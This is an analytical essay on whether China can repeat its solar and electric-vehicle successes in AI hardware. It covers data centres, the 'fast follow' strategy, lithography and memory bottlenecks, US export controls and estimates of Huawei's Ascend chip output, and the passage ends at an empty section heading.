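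The central government has tried to divide up the work of building data centres through "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a programme launched in 2022. It planned eight national hubs and ten clusters of data centres so that companies on the crowded coast can use computing in western provinces with spare land and electricity. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some of those provinces offered electricity discounts of up to half to large data centres with Chinese chips. The city of Beijing plans to use AI in making chips, from design to packaging, according to Levi Li's *Beijing's AI4Chip plan puts AI to work on EDA, fabs, advanced packaging* (2026).

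Competition among Chinese companies is a disadvantage in AI in a way that it was not in solar panels. Training a leading model takes a very large number of chips at once, so a country that is short of chips would do best to pool them. Patel suggested to Kroeber that Beijing might order Huawei and ByteDance to hand their chips to one developer. Kroeber was confident that it would not, because Huawei, ByteDance, Alibaba and Xiaomi each have money and political connections and will each pursue their own plans. Patel replied that this lowered his estimate of China's chances, and Kroeber agreed that it should. Kroeber added that the problem would go away if China could solve its chip shortage quickly.

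### Computing centres with nothing to do

Chinese critics say local governments have built computing centres nobody needs. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited reports in two Chinese outlets, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr, that up to 80 per cent of the newly built capacity was unused. Many of the investors had no experience of AI. They had put the centres in remote places with cheap power, which suits training models, just as demand was moving towards running models for users, who get quicker answers from centres nearby. When Xi complained in July 2025 that every province was choosing the same industries, he named computing power as one of them. Chan and colleagues also criticise the inefficient distribution of chips to companies.

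In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains that the plan calls for a national network to pool computing power and send work to wherever there is spare capacity. She thinks American export controls are pushing China to get more out of the hardware it already owns.

Pooling the centres' spare capacity should help with small jobs. It will help much less with training large models, which needs thousands of similar chips with fast links between them. A hundred half-empty centres with different equipment can't provide that. A solar factory that went bankrupt in 2013 could still make panels under a new owner, but an accelerator that sits idle for three years loses most of its value, because newer chips do the same work for much less money. This weakens an argument that defenders of the method could make, that waste also came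 before success in solar and cars.

### Do the skills carry over?

China's speed at building infrastructure seems to carry over to AI. In Gui'an, a development zone in the poor south-western province of Guizhou, the power company put up five substations and 130 dedicated lines for a cluster of data centres, and is building another substation that will add four gigawatts. Comparable American projects can wait up to a decade for permits and a grid connection. MERICS's *China's AI development model* reports that Beijing hopes to apply its traditional strength in infrastructure to organising computing power.

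Guizhou also shows the limits of this strength. American Affairs estimates that the province's more than fifty data centres have the computing power of about 47,000 H100s, which would need under 70 megawatts, including cooling and other electronics. Even if the province's present Chinese chips need several times as much, they could not use anything close to four more gigawatts.

The case for chips rests on what Wang and Kroeber call process knowledge. They point to Huawei, which invested billions in replacing American chips after the United States sanctioned it in 2019 and became one of China's leading semiconductor innovators. But Wang's *2025 letter* names semiconductors and aviation as the two fields where China is still substantially behind. He expects China to continue to displace Western industries over the next decade, because its successes in 2025 came from investments made ten years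 earlier and it is still investing heavily.

This rule is reasonable for most industries, but chips fit it poorly. The national chip fund began in 2014, so by this rule advanced chips should have been among the successes of 2025. SMIC's seven-nanometre chips partly meet that test. The head of a Beijing research institute, quoted in the state newspaper Global Times, lists lithography machines, design software and high-end materials as the remaining weak points, and says that in many other parts of the industry Chinese alternatives exist but perform worse. The premise fails if those gaps remain after another five years of heavy investment. The government's plan for electronics manufacturing, published in September 2026, makes closing them its top priority to 2030.

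### Cheap and good enough

Accelerators fit this premise in one respect, because buyers mostly want calculations and can often make up for slower chips by using more of them. Suppose a foreign chip costs ¥200,000 and draws 700 watts, and a Chinese one does 40 per cent as much work, costs ¥60,000 and draws 600 watts. Two and a half Chinese chips do the same work as the foreign one for ¥150,000. Over four years of constant use at ¥0.40 per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds about ¥10,000 for the foreign chip and ¥21,000 for the Chinese ones, which are still about 18 per cent cheaper in total.

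The prices are invented, but the example shows that relying on "good enough" chips only works for a country that can produce them in very large numbers, because the factory has to make two and a half times as many. Whether China can do so is a separate question. The saving is also smaller than the cost of rewriting software for a new chip, at least for the first few projects.

Most people who make this argument have AI models in mind rather than chips. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year were within a few per cent of the leading American ones and cost about a tenth as much to use. It concludes that the advantage now lies with whoever uses AI most widely. That may be right, but the models' success is poor evidence that the same method will work for hardware. Alexander says the best-known Chinese models were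 trained mainly on American chips, which their developers had stockpiled or smuggled in.

Kroeber also thinks that most of the economic benefit will come from applications, but he gives the United States a fairly strong edge in them. He says China has become more closed and more concerned with self-sufficiency, while Western companies can try out ideas on the rest of the world. Alexander and American Affairs argue that China is strongest in applications. They mostly mean factories, robots and infrastructure, whereas Kroeber's argument applies best to products that spread among consumers and businesses abroad, so both could be right. Kroeber warned Patel that he doesn't claim to understand AI very well, but he was fairly confident that China's cheap and plentiful electricity would help it there.

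### Fast follow

Alexander describes a strategy for the years before China has enough good chips of its own, which he says some observers call "fast follow". China works hard to catch up in chip production, which it expects to take about ten years. Until then it accepts somewhat worse models than America's, and uses smuggled chips and stolen technical advances to stay one or two years behind instead of four or five. Meanwhile it puts AI to work in factories, drones and weapons faster than the Americans do. In this account, a two-year-old model that runs tens of thousands of machines is worth more than a newer one that answers questions in a data centre.

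He calls this "a very practical strategy from a very practical country", though he wants the United States to stay ahead. He bases this mostly on personal conversations, but says that the AI policy writers Nathan Barnard and Dean Ball reach similar conclusions. Some official documents fit his account. The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 sets targets for AI adoption in six areas of the economy and society, 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and doesn't mention competition with America. The ten-year timetable fits less well with the electronics plan, which schedules work on the weak points in chipmaking for the next five years.

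The delay of one or two years follows from simple arithmetic. Alexander estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, and Patel says the cost of training a leading model has to rise fourfold every year. At that rate, the compute used to train a leading model grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a country with a tenth of the compute is about 20 months behind. The delay stays constant only if China's compute grows as fast as America's. If the United States had 64 times as much compute as China, the delay would be three years.

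Whether a delay of that length matters depends on what AI can do by the end of it. Alexander thinks the strategy works only if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is not close. He says the Chinese don't really believe in superintelligence, with the notable exception of Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek. American Affairs disagrees about the government, which it considers undecided. It also notes that the heads of two other developers, Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.ai), have said they are trying to build AI that can match people at almost everything.

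Wang is the most confident that China has time. He wrote in his letter that it trails in AI "but not by years", and he doubts that the first country to build a superintelligence would gain a permanent advantage from it. He thinks that if an American laboratory succeeded, Chinese ones would probably follow closely. He also explains the reasoning behind the American export controls of 2022, which was that if the contest will be over in a few years, it hardly matters that the controls push Chinese companies to develop their own chips.

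The American rules of November 2026 will test the fast-follow strategy, probably sooner than Beijing wanted. Renting Nvidia chips abroad had been one of the main ways Chinese developers kept up, and Moonshot has warned that without it a major release could take more than a year instead of six months. If other developers slow down as much, they will need large numbers of Chinese chips well before the ten years are up.

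## The view that advanced chips are different

Chinese solar firms bought foreign machines, hired people who knew how to run them, and overtook foreign competitors by practising at enormous volume. Critics of the transfer argument think Chinese firms can't repeat this with advanced chips, because nobody will sell them several of the things they need to get started. Some Chinese chip executives have made a similar point. According to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, they said in the February 2026 issue of a Chinese journal that the United States has tried to hold China back in design software, silicon wafers and manufacturing equipment, especially EUV machines.

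### From a design to a wafer

Engineers design an accelerator by writing code that describes what the chip should do, and design software turns that code into positions for the transistors and the wires between them. Two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, and an American subsidiary of Germany's Siemens sell most of this software. Chinese suppliers sell software for some of the steps. In May 2025 the US government stopped the three companies from selling to China, then lifted the ban about five weeks later during trade talks. China is strong in chip design itself. Huawei designed phone chips for TSMC's best production lines until 2020, when American rules cut off its access to them.

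Before the factory prints each layer of the pattern, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. Japanese firms are the main suppliers of both wafers and photoresist. Chinese producers' share of the main photoresists used with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines is below 1 per cent, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a June 2026 study by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

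How fine the pattern can be depends mainly on the wavelength of the light. The usual formula is

w = k × λ / NA

Here w is the width of the narrowest line, λ is the wavelength, and NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The number k depends on the factory's technique and can't in practice go much below 0.28. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines because they keep a film of pure water between the lens and the wafer, use light of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35, so their narrowest lines are about 40 nanometres wide. EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33, which gives about 12. The narrowest wires on a seven-nanometre chip are roughly 20 nanometres wide. (The "seven" is a trade name for the generation and doesn't measure the wires.)

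### Printing one layer in several passes

A factory without EUV can make a seven-nanometre chip by multipatterning, which means printing each dense layer in more than one pass. It prints every second line, etches those lines, and then prints the ones in between. Finer layers need three or four passes. TSMC made its first seven-nanometre chips this way.

Each pass adds more coating, exposure, etching and cleaning, and the new lines must be aligned to within a few nanometres. If every pass spoils 0.5 per cent of the chips, 86 per cent still work after 30 passes and 64 per cent after 90. Extra passes also take machine time, so the same number of lithography machines produces fewer wafers. This hurts SMIC more than it hurt TSMC, which could order more machines.

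Defects spoil a larger share of accelerators than of phone chips because accelerators are much larger. If a wafer has D random defects per square centimetre, the share of chips of area A with no defects is about e^(−DA). At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 90 per cent of phone chips of one square centimetre have no defects, but only 45 per cent of accelerators of eight square centimetres do. At 0.2, the shares fall to 82 and 20 per cent. Designers reduce the loss by including spare circuits. Nvidia's H100 has 144 processing blocks but uses only 132, so a chip with a few bad blocks can still be sold. Even so, a factory that makes phone chips profitably may still be far from making accelerators profitably.

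According to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, Chinese firms made their seven-nanometre chips with DUV machines they had stockpiled from the Dutch company ASML before the restrictions took effect. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. SMIC has also been trying to make five-nanometre chips, but AI Futures Project reports that it has apparently not reached a workable yield.

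### Memory and software

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is hard to make for a different reason. The manufacturer drills thousands of vertical holes through each memory chip, fills them with copper, grinds the chips thinner than a human hair and bonds eight or twelve of them together. One bad layer can ruin the whole stack. CXMT, China's leading maker of ordinary memory, was founded only in 2016 and is trying to catch up with SK Hynix, which began mass-producing new generations of HBM in 2022 and 2024. Since December 2024, American rules have barred HBM sales to China, including those by South Korean firms, whose factories use American technology.

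The last dependency is CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007. It lets programmers use the thousands of small processors in a GPU at once, and it comes with libraries of routines that Nvidia's engineers tune for each new chip. Most AI developers never write these routines, so if they use another company's chips, they need that company's libraries to be as good. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers on site, but had gone back to Nvidia's chips for training.

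Software is probably the weakest part of the case against transfer, because Chinese programmers can improve Huawei's libraries without buying anything from abroad. But better software can't make up for missing lithography machines.

### How much practice helps

The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994) that the cost of making memory chips fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output between 1974 and 1992. That is faster than the rate Barwick and colleagues found for car batteries. But experience with one generation of chips usually did little to cut the cost of the next.

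Chip generations are short, whereas a battery maker can keep improving the same basic cell for a decade. TSMC went from seven-nanometre to five-nanometre production in two years and now makes two-nanometre chips. Nvidia used to replace its main data-centre chip about every two years and has been moving to a yearly schedule.

The leader also learns from a much larger volume. Suppose one factory has made ten times as many chips of a given generation as its rival. That is 3.3 doublings, so at a learning rate of 20 per cent its unit cost is a little under half the rival's. If the rival's cumulative output quadruples every year while the leader's doubles, the rival needs 3.3 years to catch up, and by then the leader's best customers have moved on to the next generation.

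The argument from short generations has a weakness. If practice starts over with each generation, the leader also loses part of its advantage, and a newcomer that starts the next generation on time can compete on nearly equal terms. Samsung entered memory chips in 1983 with a design licensed from the American firm Micron and led the world market within about a decade. SMIC would need up-to-date machines to do the same. The learning curve therefore makes chips different from batteries only in combination with a lack of equipment, which makes SMIC start each generation years late.

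### Knowledge held by a few firms

ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and its customers sold the first chips made with the technology in 2019. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and the company relies on about 5,100 suppliers. The optics come from a subsidiary of the German firm Zeiss. The subsidiary works exclusively with ASML, which owns 24.9 per cent of it. ASML bought Cymer, the maker of its light source, in 2013. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML to keep EUV development going through more than a decade of losses. TSMC's engineers worked so closely with ASML that the division director responsible for EUV called the two companies "one team".

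Much of what these firms know is not written down. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, asked seven industry experts what China most lacked for making chip equipment. They rated skilled people about as important as money, blueprints and machines to reverse-engineer combined. Wang and Kroeber consider this kind of process knowledge China's greatest asset, but in advanced chips the engineers who have it are Dutch, German, American and Taiwanese.

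Firms can gain expertise by hiring people from competitors. SMIC became a serious competitor after it hired Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung and brought a group of engineers with him. Hiring works well when a firm needs a few dozen experts in one process, but building an EUV machine requires experts in optics, lasers, vacuum systems, materials and control software who can work together.

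### Where Made in China 2025 succeeded and failed

The ten sectors of Made in China 2025 offer a rough test, since they all had state support over the same ten years. In a November 2025 review, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission compared their results with the targets in the Green Book. The table gives some of the results.

| Field | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, share of home demand met by local production | 50 per cent by 2020 | 16.6 per cent in 2020 |
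| Chipmaking equipment, Chinese share of home market | 50 per cent by 2020 | 16 per cent in late 2024 |
| Computer-controlled machine tools, Chinese share of home market | 80 per cent by 2025 | About 33 per cent |
| Industrial robots, Chinese share of home market | 70 per cent by 2025 | 52 per cent |
| Main passenger jets, Chinese share of home market | 10 per cent by 2025 | 7 per cent |
| Ships, internationally known builders | More than five | Five of the world's top ten in 2024 |

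China met most of its goals in electric vehicles, electrical equipment, ships, space equipment, and medicines and medical devices. The US Chamber of Commerce, in its preface to the study by Boullenois and colleagues, also lists communications equipment as a success and high-end chips and aerospace as gaps, but it counts biomedicine as a gap. The Commission blames the failures on markets where a few foreign firms dominate and keep specialised knowledge to themselves, and where entry takes very large investment.

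Missing the chip targets is weaker evidence of policy failure than it seems. Two semiconductor analysts quoted by the Commission, Dan Kim and John VerWey, thought the targets rested on "highly questionable assumptions" from the start. China also did well in ordinary chips, raising its share of world capacity for logic chips of 28 nanometres and above, which cars and appliances use, from 19 per cent in 2015 to 33 per cent in 2023. The pattern is similar in machine tools, where Chinese firms have over 99 per cent of the home market for the simplest tools but had only 8 per cent for the best ones in 2018. In both industries, state support won China the low end of the market much sooner than the high end, and AI accelerators are high-end chips.

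Aircraft are the most useful comparison, because China had joint ventures with foreign aviation firms and faced much looser export controls than it does in chips. It still missed all seven aviation targets the Commission checked. The C919, a passenger jet meant to compete with Boeing and Airbus, reached its first airline in 2023 instead of 2020, and China's own engine for it is still in trials. This suggests that even without American restrictions, Chinese firms would have found the most advanced chips very hard to make.

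### Failed chip projects

Wasteful spending on chips has also produced less than wasteful spending on cars did. In 2017 a company called HSMC, or Hongxin, promised Wuhan a ¥128 billion factory that would make 14-nanometre chips and then seven-nanometre ones. Its founders had no experience in the industry, but a district government put in money, and the company hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC. HSMC bought an immersion lithography machine from ASML and soon pledged it as security for a bank loan. Construction stopped when the money ran out in 2020. The district government took over the project and dismissed the staff the next year, before the factory had made any chips for sale.

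Tsinghua Unigroup, an offshoot of Tsinghua University in Beijing, was far larger. It borrowed heavily to buy chip companies, and in 2015 it tried to buy Micron for $23 billion. It defaulted on a ¥1.3 billion bond in November 2020 and went into bankruptcy proceedings in 2021, and new investors took it over in 2022. In 2025 a court gave its former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption. The national chip fund, whose head was also jailed, had invested in a Unigroup subsidiary.

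City officials could judge a carmaker by its sales, but a chip factory takes years to produce anything, and few people outside the industry can tell whether its plan makes sense. HSMC could therefore keep raising money for a long time. China also has few experienced chip engineers, and a bad project wastes their time as well as the state's money.

But some of the spending worked. YMTC, the Unigroup subsidiary that the national fund had backed, survived its parent's bankruptcy and is now China's leading maker of flash memory, which stores data in phones. About half its equipment came from American suppliers before the United States restricted it in 2022. YMTC is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

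### What the export controls block

The United States persuaded the Dutch government to block ASML's EUV sales to China in 2019, before it had general controls on AI chips. The first broad rules came on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips, including the H100. It also required licences to send American equipment to factories there making logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres and below, and for Americans to work for those factories.

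Later rules closed gaps in the first ones:

- In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands restricted their own chipmaking equipment, including ASML's better immersion machines. In October the United States also blocked the slower chips that Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2022 limits.
- In December 2024 the United States added HBM and more kinds of equipment.
- In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for AI chips that would have covered the whole world. The Trump administration said four months later that it would not enforce it.

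The Trump administration has also loosened some controls. It stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a weaker chip, to China in April 2025 and allowed sales again that summer. In December 2025 the president said Nvidia could also sell the stronger H200 there.

The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the limits on shipments by using chips in other countries over the internet (BIS 2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to firms with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of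 bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000 points and the threshold is around 750 H100s. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips or more. Networked data centres that work as one are counted together, and centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer's headquarters are in the United States. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule and tightens controls on chips that Chinese companies design and foreign factories make. Factories already had to presume that an advanced chip from a designer without American approval was a data-centre chip and needed a licence. They now have fewer ways to show that a chip is not for data centres.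 Biren and several other Chinese designers of AI chips have no factories. Biren says it now buys its manufacturing and packaging inside China, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026).

Chinese firms can still buy some of ASML's older immersion machines. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would bar ASML from selling or servicing these machines in China and put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that a complete ban would only make China work harder on developing its own machines, and that selling it tools more than ten years old keeps it behind. He has an obvious interest in the sales, but the battery industry supports his argument, since Chinese firms gained experience there when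 China kept Korean makers out.

Governments imposed these controls and could lift them. If ASML were free to sell EUV machines to SMIC, China might well make competitive accelerators within several years, and most of the case in this section would no longer hold. Critics of transfer are therefore predicting American and Dutch policy as well as technology.

### Earlier doubts about Chinese industry

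Defenders of the transfer argument reply that foreigners have underestimated China many times. Established carmakers dismissed Chinese electric cars until they were losing customers to them. Huawei overtook Ericsson and Nokia in telecoms equipment, despite their decades of experience. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a seven-nanometre chip made by SMIC, which surprised many people in Washington who thought the export controls had made that impossible.

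This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that China will fail, but a weaker reason to expect success on the same schedule, because in the earlier industries foreign companies were willing to supply what China lacked. Foreign equipment makers sold complete production lines to Chinese solar firms. Siemens and its rivals shared train technology, Tesla trained suppliers in Shanghai, and Huawei could buy American chips and software until 2019. Jet engines are a closer match to EUV machines. Only three companies make large commercial jet engines, and China has worked for many years on its own engines without getting one into airline service.

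### China's own lithography machines

China has made progress with immersion machines. In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making them. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, with the first going to the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Some critical parts of the Chinese machines come from Japan.

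The Chinese lithography machine that has attracted the most attention comes from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai firm with ties to Huawei. SMIC and Huawei are both testing it. It uses Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML (Stanciuc 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, based on Financial Times reporting). Huawei invests in the tool suppliers and persuades chip factories to try their tools. Until recently, nobody in China had both the money and the influence to do that.

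EUV is much further off. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a government laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype in early 2025. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built it with parts from old ASML machines and from Nikon and Canon. An EUV machine makes its light by firing lasers at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second, and focuses it with mirrors that take Zeiss months to make. When the article was published, the Shenzhen machine could make the light but had not produced a working chip, mainly because the team couldn't get optics as good as Zeiss's. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

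Some announcements since then have been less impressive than they sounded. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it says has 90 per cent Chinese components, and promised mass production in three to five years. Its output was 15 watts (Levi Li, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, 2026), compared with about 250 watts for ASML's first production machines. Weaker light requires longer exposures, so a machine with this source might print about ten wafers an hour, while ASML's printed more than a hundred. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suggests in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) that China may publicise such prototypes to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

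Making a working chip on a prototype machine is much easier than making thousands of wafers a month at a tolerable cost. AI Futures Project used ASML's history to forecast when China will manage such production with its own EUV machines. It judged the Shenzhen prototype roughly equal to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began making five-nanometre chips with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later, and the same interval from 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. A second method, which counts from the start of each country's effort, gives 2038 to 2044. For large-scale seven-nanometre production with Chinese immersion machines, the two methods give dates between 2032 and 2038. Analysts at UBS also think a Chinese EUV machine is unlikely within ten years, but they expect high-volume production of immersion machines in two to five years.

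These forecasts are based on the history of one company, ASML, and China has both advantages and disadvantages that ASML did not. China knows which approach worked, can steal or hire some of the knowledge, and has a government that will pay for years without profit. Increasingly capable AI may also speed up the simulation and software work, a possibility that AI Futures Project calls a large source of uncertainty and does not include in its forecast dates. But China's suppliers of optics and materials have far less experience than Zeiss, and SMIC knows less about working at the frontier than TSMC did. The late 2030s seem a reasonable central guess for EUV in volume, though the early 2030s would not be very surprising.

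The July news from Shanghai doesn't contradict the AI Futures forecast from a month earlier, since the forecast was about large-scale seven-nanometre production and the new machines are still unproven on a production line. SMEE, the older state-backed toolmaker, finished a prototype of a 90-nanometre machine in 2011 and has still not sold it commercially, because chipmakers preferred ASML's. But SMIC can no longer buy new immersion machines from ASML for its advanced lines, so it has a strong reason to put up with worse Chinese ones and help improve them.

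## How many AI chips China can make

Huawei makes more AI accelerators than any other Chinese company. It produced about 800,000 in 2025 and will produce about 1.5 million in 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI computing. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's output at 4.5 million in 2025 and 5.9 million in 2026, and an Nvidia accelerator does several times as much work as one of Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei's near doubling of output under American sanctions is therefore weaker support for the transfer argument than it first appears.

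Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same calculations per second. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, half as many as an H100, so 100,000 of them count as 50,000 H100-equivalents. On this scale Huawei's output in 2026 is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia. The top of Epoch AI's range is 6 per cent.

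Other estimates of Huawei's output differ, sometimes by a factor of two. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put 2025 output at 805,000 accelerators, including 653,000 910Cs, the best Ascend chip that year. (This is Dylan Patel of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel.) IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies only about 300,000 in 2025.

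The market-research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Huawei would need to ship more than 900,000 in the second half to reach the 2026 figure of 1.5 million. This is possible because a new version of the Ascend 950 was due late in the year, but *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up.

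| Source | Date of estimate | Huawei, 2025 | Huawei, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | Under 1 million without new foreign memory |
| Bloomberg, in IEEE ComSoc | 2025 | About 300,000 (910C only) | About 600,000 (910C only) |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| IDC, in Zhang | 2026 | | 572,000 in the first half |

Forecasts for 2027 are vaguer. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese companies' production capacity will fall from 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2 per cent in 2027. Investors in Shanghai are more hopeful. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) quotes a fund manager on market talk that Huawei's capacity could rise from tens of thousands of chips a month to more than 100,000, or several hundred thousand. Both could be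 right, because Huawei's output can grow quickly and still shrink relative to Nvidia's.

Huawei's Chinese rivals are much smaller. By IDC's count, Alibaba's chip unit had 7 per cent of the Chinese market in the first half of 2026, Cambricon 5 per cent, Baidu's chip unit 4 per cent and Hygon 3 per cent. The market totalled about two million accelerators, so Cambricon shipped roughly 100,000. It was aiming for 500,000 in the full year, according to *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* in Tom's Hardware.

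### The Ascend chips

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places one version of the Ascend 950 between Nvidia's H100 and its next model, the H200, while Epoch AI gives it half the performance of an H100. The estimates probably differ because of the number format. The 950 can work with 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but quicker to process, and does about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on them. An H100 does about as many on 8-bit numbers but can't use the 4-bit format directly. The two chips may perform similarly when running a trained model in 4 bits, but the H100 is clearly better for most training.

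Nvidia has released two generations of chips since the H100. Its B300 does nearly seven times as many 4-bit operations per second as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an earlier comparison by the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, put the gap at about five times, rising to seventeen.

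In September 2026 Huawei said that one version of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, would come out in the first quarter of 2027 and another in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). According to Peddie, the training version is three quarters ahead of the old schedule. Huawei plans to double performance with each of the next two generations. SMIC's best process fits only half as many transistors per square millimetre as the one TSMC will use for Nvidia's next chips, so most of the improvement has to come from putting more silicon into each package.

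In the longer term, Huawei is relying on "LogicFolding", which stacks layers of processor circuits on top of each other. It has started with phone chips, whose small size makes stacking more practical. If 70 per cent of small phone chips work, about half of two-chip stacks will work. At the same defect rate, only 12 per cent of very large accelerator chips would work, and about 1 per cent of two-chip stacks. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend AI chip made this way in 2030.

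### Calculating the ceiling

A finished accelerator needs processor chips and memory, and a factory with plenty of one and little of the other can only build as many accelerators as the scarcer part allows. The calculation is

accelerators = min(W × d × y / n, M / m)

Here W is the number of wafers, d the number of chips that fit on each wafer, y the yield, and n the number of processor chips in one accelerator. M is the number of memory stacks available and m the number in one accelerator. "Min" means the smaller of the two results.

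The Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with HBM, has two processor chips of about 400 square millimetres and four memory stacks. A wafer has room for about 140 such chips. SMIC's yield is not public, but Epoch AI works through an example in which 70 per cent of Huawei's phone chips, which measure 137 square millimetres, have no defects. The same density of defects would leave about 35 per cent of the 950's chips working. Suppose Ascend chips get 10,000 wafers a month, or 120,000 a year. The processor side then allows

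120,000 × 140 × 0.35 / 2 ≈ 2.9 million accelerators.

For the memory side, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's leading memory maker, to produce about two million HBM stacks in 2026. At four stacks each, that is enough for

2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 accelerators.

The smaller number is the limit, so China could make 500,000 of these accelerators, and about five-sixths of the processor chips would have no memory. If SMIC doubled its yield to 70 per cent, it could supply chips for 5.9 million accelerators, but output would stay at 500,000. If the memory maker delivered only one million stacks, output would fall to 250,000. Epoch AI more recently estimated that CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC, can supply enough HBM for about 240,000 accelerators in 2026.

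### How Huawei got to 1.5 million

Huawei could not have reached anything near 1.5 million accelerators with Chinese HBM alone. In Epoch AI's breakdown, only about one in six relies on it. Half of the total, 750,000, are Ascend 950PRs, which use a slower kind of memory that CXMT can already make in bulk. Another 430,000 are 910Cs with foreign HBM, mostly from a stockpile. The remaining 320,000 are 950DTs, about 80,000 with smuggled memory and the rest with Chinese HBM.

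The 950PR was a clever way around the HBM shortage. A model first reads a question, which takes a lot of calculation and relatively little movement of data, and then writes the answer word by word, which needs fast memory. Huawei sells the 950PR for the reading stage and keeps its scarce HBM for chips that do the writing. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and predicted that without more foreign HBM Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026. Huawei sold 572,000 in six months, so that prediction will probably be wrong. Believers in Chinese manufacturing expect this sort of adaptation, and sceptics whose argument relies on a single bottleneck should take it seriously.

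The 2025 figures overstate what Chinese factories could do by themselves, because production relied partly on stockpiled foreign parts. Chinese firms bought about 13 million HBM stacks before American rules stopped the trade at the end of 2024, including seven million from Samsung in the month between the rules' announcement and the date they took effect. The 13 million stacks were enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, which use eight each. Huawei had also obtained more than 2.9 million processor chips from TSMC, in violation of the controls, and used them while SMIC learned to make them. Epoch AI expects the stockpiled memory to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

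### SMIC's wafers

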